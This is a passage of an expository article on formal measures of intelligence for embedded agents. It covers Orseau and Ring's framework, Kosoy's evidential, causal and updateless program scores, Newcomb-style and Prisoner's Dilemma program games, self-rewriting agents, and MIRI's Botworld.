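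The definition doesn't require a self-model either. An embedded agent changes its surroundings by calculating, so a full calculation of its effects would have to include the calculation itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty by evaluating every string from outside and selecting the best. The selected program will handle self-reference only as far as doing so raises its score. Against `LineCounter`, no program can score more than 3, and `Constant` scores 3 without any beliefs about itself. Choosing the program can therefore remove the dualist's loss without producing an agent that understands itself.

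### How much the measure assumes

Almost everything in the formula depends on $\rho$, which has to describe the agent's whole world. For example, if $\rho$ describes a world that overwrites the region with zeros at the second step, and the utility depends only on later steps, every string has the same value. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

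In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) objects that $\rho$ must already express the designers' beliefs about the environment, so the measure doesn't explain how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Orseau and Ring say they greatly lack insight into $\rho$. They also point out that no reward-seeking agent is best in every world that contains its code, since for any agent, some world rewards every other agent but never that one.

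They defend the model on the grounds that it includes facts Russell's leaves out for simplicity, such as that the environment runs agents and can destroy them. Soares shows why this matters with a game in which an agent stands before a box of prizes. It can take one prize, worth 1, or crack the box open and take ten, worth 10. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

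A program that takes one prize immediately earns 1, while one that carries out the long calculation overheats and earns nothing. A program in which the designer had already stored the result could open the box while cool and earn 10. The last two programs choose the same action, so a measure based only on actions can't explain why one earns 10 and the other nothing.

Soares uses the game to raise a different problem. To score an embedded agent, someone must say what it "could have done", and whether it could have opened the box without overheating depends on its hardware. Orseau and Ring instead ask what would have happened if a different string had been in the same place.

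### What should I program into my robot?

In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy also found Orseau and Ring's framework too general unless something constrains $\rho$. She proposed starting from what a programmer knows. This must include at least roughly how the robot's hardware works, since nobody can program a machine without some idea of what it does.

A sequel from 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, makes this precise. Let $N$ be the programmer's model of the robot and its surroundings. Each hypothesis $H$ about the universe gets a weight proportional to

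$$w(H) = 2^{-L(H)}\,\bigl(1 - e^{-t(H)/\tau}\bigr)$$

where $L(H)$ is its length in bits, $t(H)$ is how long the universe it describes behaves as $N$ says, and $\tau$ is how long the programmer expects $N$ to hold. Suppose $\tau$ is 100 steps. A hypothesis that contradicts $N$ at once gets no weight, one that departs from it after 10 steps keeps about a tenth of the weight its length would give it, and one that never departs keeps all of it.

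The robot can therefore discover that its programmer was wrong about the hardware, but it starts with some reason to trust its own calculations. An agent that could not trust its own calculations at all could not deduce anything. Kosoy conjectured that above a critical value of $\tau$, a robot can use what it knows to learn more.

Kosoy regards a program's score as the value of choosing that program in answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?" The score then depends on which decision theory one uses to evaluate that choice.

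For example, suppose a designer must choose between DefectBot and FairBot as the program for a robot. The robot will play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs, against opponents from a large population. A share $c$ of them are CooperateBots, a share $x$ are FairBots, and the rest are DefectBots. As before, DefectBot averages $1 + 2c$ and FairBot averages $1 + c + x$, so the designer should submit FairBot if $x$ exceeds $c$ and DefectBot if $c$ exceeds $x$. With 20% CooperateBots and 50% FairBots, FairBot earns 1.7 and DefectBot 1.4. With 50% CooperateBots and 20% FairBots, FairBot still earns 1.7 but DefectBot earns 2. A designer who uses CDT can reach these conclusions, because her choice of program causes the opponents' response.

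### Evidential, causal and updateless scores

The three theories can disagree when the designer is unsure what the world is like. Let $q$ be the program in the robot's memory when it starts and $U$ the resulting utility. The evidential score of a program $Q$ is the utility to expect on learning that the robot contains it:

$$I_{\text{EDT}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid q = Q\,]$$

For the causal score, Kosoy imagines a "divine intervention" that writes $Q$ into the memory whatever happened before. In the notation of Pearl's do-operator, this is

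$$I_{\text{CDT}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U \mid do(q = Q)\,]$$

Suppose the designer thinks the population is equally likely to be trusting, with 60% CooperateBots and 20% FairBots, or wary, with 10% CooperateBots and no FairBots. Suppose also that robots of this model usually contain FairBot where the population is trusting. Finding FairBot in the robot's memory would then raise the probability of the trusting population to 0.8, and finding DefectBot would lower it to 0.2.

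| | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the trusting population | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Payoff in the wary population | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Evidential score | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| Causal score | 1.45 | 1.70 |

DefectBot earns more in both populations, yet the evidential score is higher for FairBot because worlds whose robots contain FairBot tend to be richer. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure, with smoking in place of the choice of program. The causal score avoids this mistake because the intervention leaves each population's probability at one half.

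The causal score fails when someone has predicted the program. Kosoy gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which another agent predicts the robot's program and fills the boxes accordingly before the robot starts. The intervention changes the robot's memory but not what is in the boxes, so a program that takes both boxes scores higher, even though robots that contain it usually find less money.

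Kosoy's first updateless proposal compares two predictors of $U$ that have the same limited time. Both are given the physics of the universe, but only one is also given the robot's program. With almost no time, neither can use its information, and with unlimited time the other predictor can derive the program. At intermediate time limits, having the program improves the prediction, and Kosoy evaluates the decision at the limit where it helps most. A program counts as maximally intelligent if it is the best one to write in the sort of universe that would produce it. This definition is circular, and Kosoy had not shown that any such program exists. It also doesn't rank the other programs.

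The 2014 version gives every program a score:

$$I_{\text{UDT}}(Q) = \sum_H w(H)\;\mathbb{E}_{\max}\bigl[\,U(H) \mid q(H) = Q\,\bigr]$$

after scaling the weights to add up to 1. Here $q(H)$ is the program that the robot contains if $H$ is true, and $U(H)$ is the utility. A hypothesis may already determine the robot's program, so supposing that it contains $Q$ can be supposing something false. To make sense of this, Kosoy uses a theory of logical uncertainty that Fallenstein had proposed. It begins by giving every mathematical statement a probability of one half, as if fair coins decided which are true. It then rules out every combination of results that leads to a contradiction of length $D$ or less. As $D$ grows, the probability of any provable statement reaches 1. The subscript "max" means that the calculation uses the largest $D$ at which nobody can yet refute the claim that the robot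 contains $Q$.

The supposition doesn't change the weights of the hypotheses, so FairBot gets no credit for being common in richer worlds. But within each hypothesis, the supposition can still affect anything with a short logical connection to the program, such as a prediction of what the program will do. Kosoy reports that the underlying rule gives the natural values in a simple model of Newcomb's problem. In a problem like the five-and-ten, the rule works because the result of each action has a short proof, while a proof of which action the agent takes is long. The rule therefore relies on a program's consequences being easier to work out than the program itself. A reader suspected that stopping the analysis just before it reveals the answer might cause other problems.

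The score also depends on $N$ in a way that keeps it from being fully updateless. Other things being equal, the best program pays in counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't pay if the robot would not have existed had the coin landed the other way. With a simple $N$, the utility is defined only for worlds that contain the robot, so the program ignores what would happen in a world without it.

### Why there is no simple best program

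Under the Legg–Hutter measure, which ignores how an agent computes its actions, the best agent, AIXI, has a one-line definition. Kosoy found no comparable description of the highest-scoring program under her own measure, even among programs of a fixed length. Computing AIXI's action would take forever, and on a real machine every calculation takes time and has side effects.

Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 10 but loses 1 for each second it spends thinking. Without thinking, it finds the right action half the time, so it expects 5. On fast hardware, three seconds of thought raise its chance to 90%, so it expects $9 - 3 = 6$. On slower hardware, the same thinking takes six seconds, so it expects only $9 - 6 = 3$ and would do better to act without thinking. The best program for the fast robot is not the best for the slow one. No general formula for choosing actions can settle how long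 to think without taking into account the machine that runs the program.

The best program may also be unable to rely on all the mathematics its designer used to select it. The measure uses a formal system to assign probabilities to statements, but such a system can't prove its own soundness. Kosoy acknowledged that a robot might therefore be unable to use the system's full strength in its own reasoning. The program may then be unable to justify trusting itself, even when its designer can show that it has the highest score.

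### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A robot that can overwrite its own memory can choose its next program while it is running, just as its designer chose its first. If it uses CDT, it will choose the program it expects to cause the best results. Kosoy hoped that connecting the two views of a program, as an agent and as a decision, might help explain self-improving AI.

Suppose an agent using CDT can rewrite itself at 11:00 and will face Newcomb's problem in the afternoon. If the predictor is due to scan the agent's memory at noon, the agent will rewrite itself to take one box, because its new program will cause the prediction.

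If the predictor scanned it at 10:00, nothing that the agent does at 11:00 can affect the opaque box, so it prefers to take both. An agent that doesn't yet know which predictor it will meet would write something like this:

```
def Successor(history):
    if scan_time(history) > rewrite_time:
        return "one box"
    else:
        return "both boxes"
```

The successor does well against later scans but not against earlier ones. A competent predictor that examined the original program at 10:00 could work out what it would become and leave the opaque box empty. An agent using UDT would take one box in both cases. A CDT agent that rewrites itself therefore doesn't become a UDT agent, because its successor treats otherwise identical predictors differently depending on whether they scanned before or after 11:00.

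The same applies in a program game. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before its opponents read its code is in the designer's position, so with the choice used above it becomes FairBot if $x$ exceeds $c$. If they have already read its code, rewriting can change only the agent's own move, so it defects. Rewriting also doesn't help if the opponents read an old copy, even if the agent makes the change hours before the game.

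### Botworld

In April 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released Botworld, a simple world for studying such agents. Soares and Fallenstein designed it as a grid of cells in which robots move around, carry items, and build or destroy one another. Each robot contains a small computer with numbered registers, including one for its current program, one for its input, and one for the command it will carry out next. A program can overwrite the register that holds it, and other robots can inspect all the registers. Soares (2014) also published the code as a single Haskell module in *Illiterate Botworld*.

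In each step, the world first carries out the robots' commands, then runs their computers for a limited time. The human player, who is not one of the robots, chooses the program that a robot starts with and is scored on what the robots in the player's home square are carrying at the end. This makes the player a designer in Kosoy's sense.

*Exploring Botworld* introduces four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two robots start in their players' home squares, each carrying an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other player. Each robot either stays or moves into the other's square. If both move, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1. If only one moves, its player gets nothing and the other gets $3. Moving is therefore cooperating, and the payoffs are the same as those used so far. Because the game lasts only one step, neither robot has time to inspect the other before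 choosing.

In a longer game called Precommitment, the player's robot carries cargo worth $1, and a robot named Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade, but it can't simulate a large program to check whether the other robot will keep its side of the bargain. So it inspects that robot's first eight registers and drops its cargo only if they hold a simple program that will plainly drop the $1 cargo and then wait. To win, the player's robot must enter Omega's square, load this program, carry out the exchange, and start another program that takes the $100 cargo home.

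A short program written for this game can collect the $100, but AIXI*tl* never can, however long it trains. It can learn to drop its cargo at the right moment, but it writes only to the output register, so the registers that Omega inspects still contain AIXI*tl*. Rewarding an agent for having a particular program may look unfair, but Omega does it because it needs evidence that the other robot will trade, and a simple program is the only evidence it can check.

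Soares and Fallenstein intended Botworld to provide small test cases for theories of agency rather than a realistic world. It keeps a boundary between robots and their surroundings, because the robots' registers are not made of anything smaller. Robots can still cross that boundary by inspecting or destroying one another. Their computers also give off no heat, so Botworld would need extra rules to include the game with the thermometer.

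### Does a running agent choose its program?

The most direct objection to treating code as something an agent chooses came from Soares, who told a LessWrong reader that agents using timeless or updateless decision theory choose their strategy and not their source code. The reader asked how this could be, given that an agent cooperates with its copy because both run the same code. The reply was that the agent already has its code, and recognises that a copy with the same code must act the same way. The reader then wondered whether such an agent makes any choice at all. A commenter answered that the agent chooses while the code is running, by comparing the options and selecting one.

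Orseau and Ring accept something close to Soares's view. In their model, the environment's computation on the initial string determines everything the agent does, so only those who wrote the string genuinely choose. An agent that can rewrite itself escapes part of the objection because it chooses its future program, but it makes that choice using the program it already has. In the opening game, where the opponent has read the code before the agent starts to calculate, the agent can learn from the ranking of programs only what its programmer should have written.

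A running agent can use this ranking only if its design connects its present choice to its source code. Policy-dependent source code and Kosoy's precursor-based rules are attempts to make that connection. Without it, the ranking is still useful to anyone deciding which agent to build. For example, it can place a program that uses UDT above others, even though that program does not evaluate whether it should have been a different one.

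### The designer's own program

Orseau and Ring add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent is ultimately a product of the world's initial conditions. If others can predict or copy the process that produces a designer's choice, the original problem applies to that choice too. In Kosoy's measure, the process that selects the robot's program is uncertain. She thinks this reflects a real uncertainty, because people who make decisions don't know their own algorithms.

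Suppose that 40% of the population are CooperateBots and 10% are FairBots. Designers who think exactly like this one will submit the other half, so their programs will match hers. Her program and theirs will each earn an average of 2 if they are all FairBots and 1.8 if they are all DefectBots. A designer using UDT compares these averages and submits FairBot.

A designer using CDT holds the other submissions fixed. If she expects her counterparts to submit DefectBot, she calculates that FairBot would earn 1.5 and DefectBot 1.8, so she submits DefectBot. Her counterparts reason the same way, so her expectation is correct. If they had all expected FairBot instead, they would all have submitted it, and that expectation would also have been correct. Choosing a program gives her a better option than choosing a move would, but CDT doesn't ensure that she takes it.

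The regress remains a problem even though a measure can rank programs without anyone choosing among them, because someone must first fix how to calculate the ranking. Evidential, causal and updateless scores rank programs differently, and deciding between these scores raises the same dispute as deciding between actions.

### A text and the machine that runs it

Evaluating programs also assumes that a text has definite effects, but its behaviour depends on the machine that runs it. Michael Timothy Bennett calls the separation of software from the hardware that interprets it "computational dualism". On a machine that reads D as an instruction to cooperate, `Constant` cooperates. It still has two lines, so `LineCounter` cooperates too, and `Constant` earns 2 instead of the 3 it earned on the other machine. A designer who places the agent's body in the world but treats its program as an abstract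 object therefore keeps a form of dualism.

Each of the measures above, however, scores the effect of putting a particular text in a particular machine. Russell fixes the computer in advance, Orseau and Ring have the environment do the computing, and Kosoy includes the hardware in $N$. Tying the score to a machine answers the objection but makes the measure less general, because a program's score on one machine may be unrelated to its score on another.

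The designer's model of the machine can also be wrong or incomplete. Kosoy notes that if $N$ doesn't allow for the robot's destruction, a robot that discovers it is mortal must revise its idea of what the world contains, with unpredictable results. It might conclude, for instance, that its machine will leave behind some kind of ghost that behaves at random. She recommends including destruction in $N$ from the start.

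In Orseau and Ring's model, the program is clearly separate from the rest of the world only when the programmers write the first string. After that, the agent's pattern may drift out of its original cells or mix with its surroundings, and the region the utility function examines may grow to include the whole environment. The programmers can choose exactly which bits to write, but Orseau and Ring leave open which later parts of the world count as the same agent.
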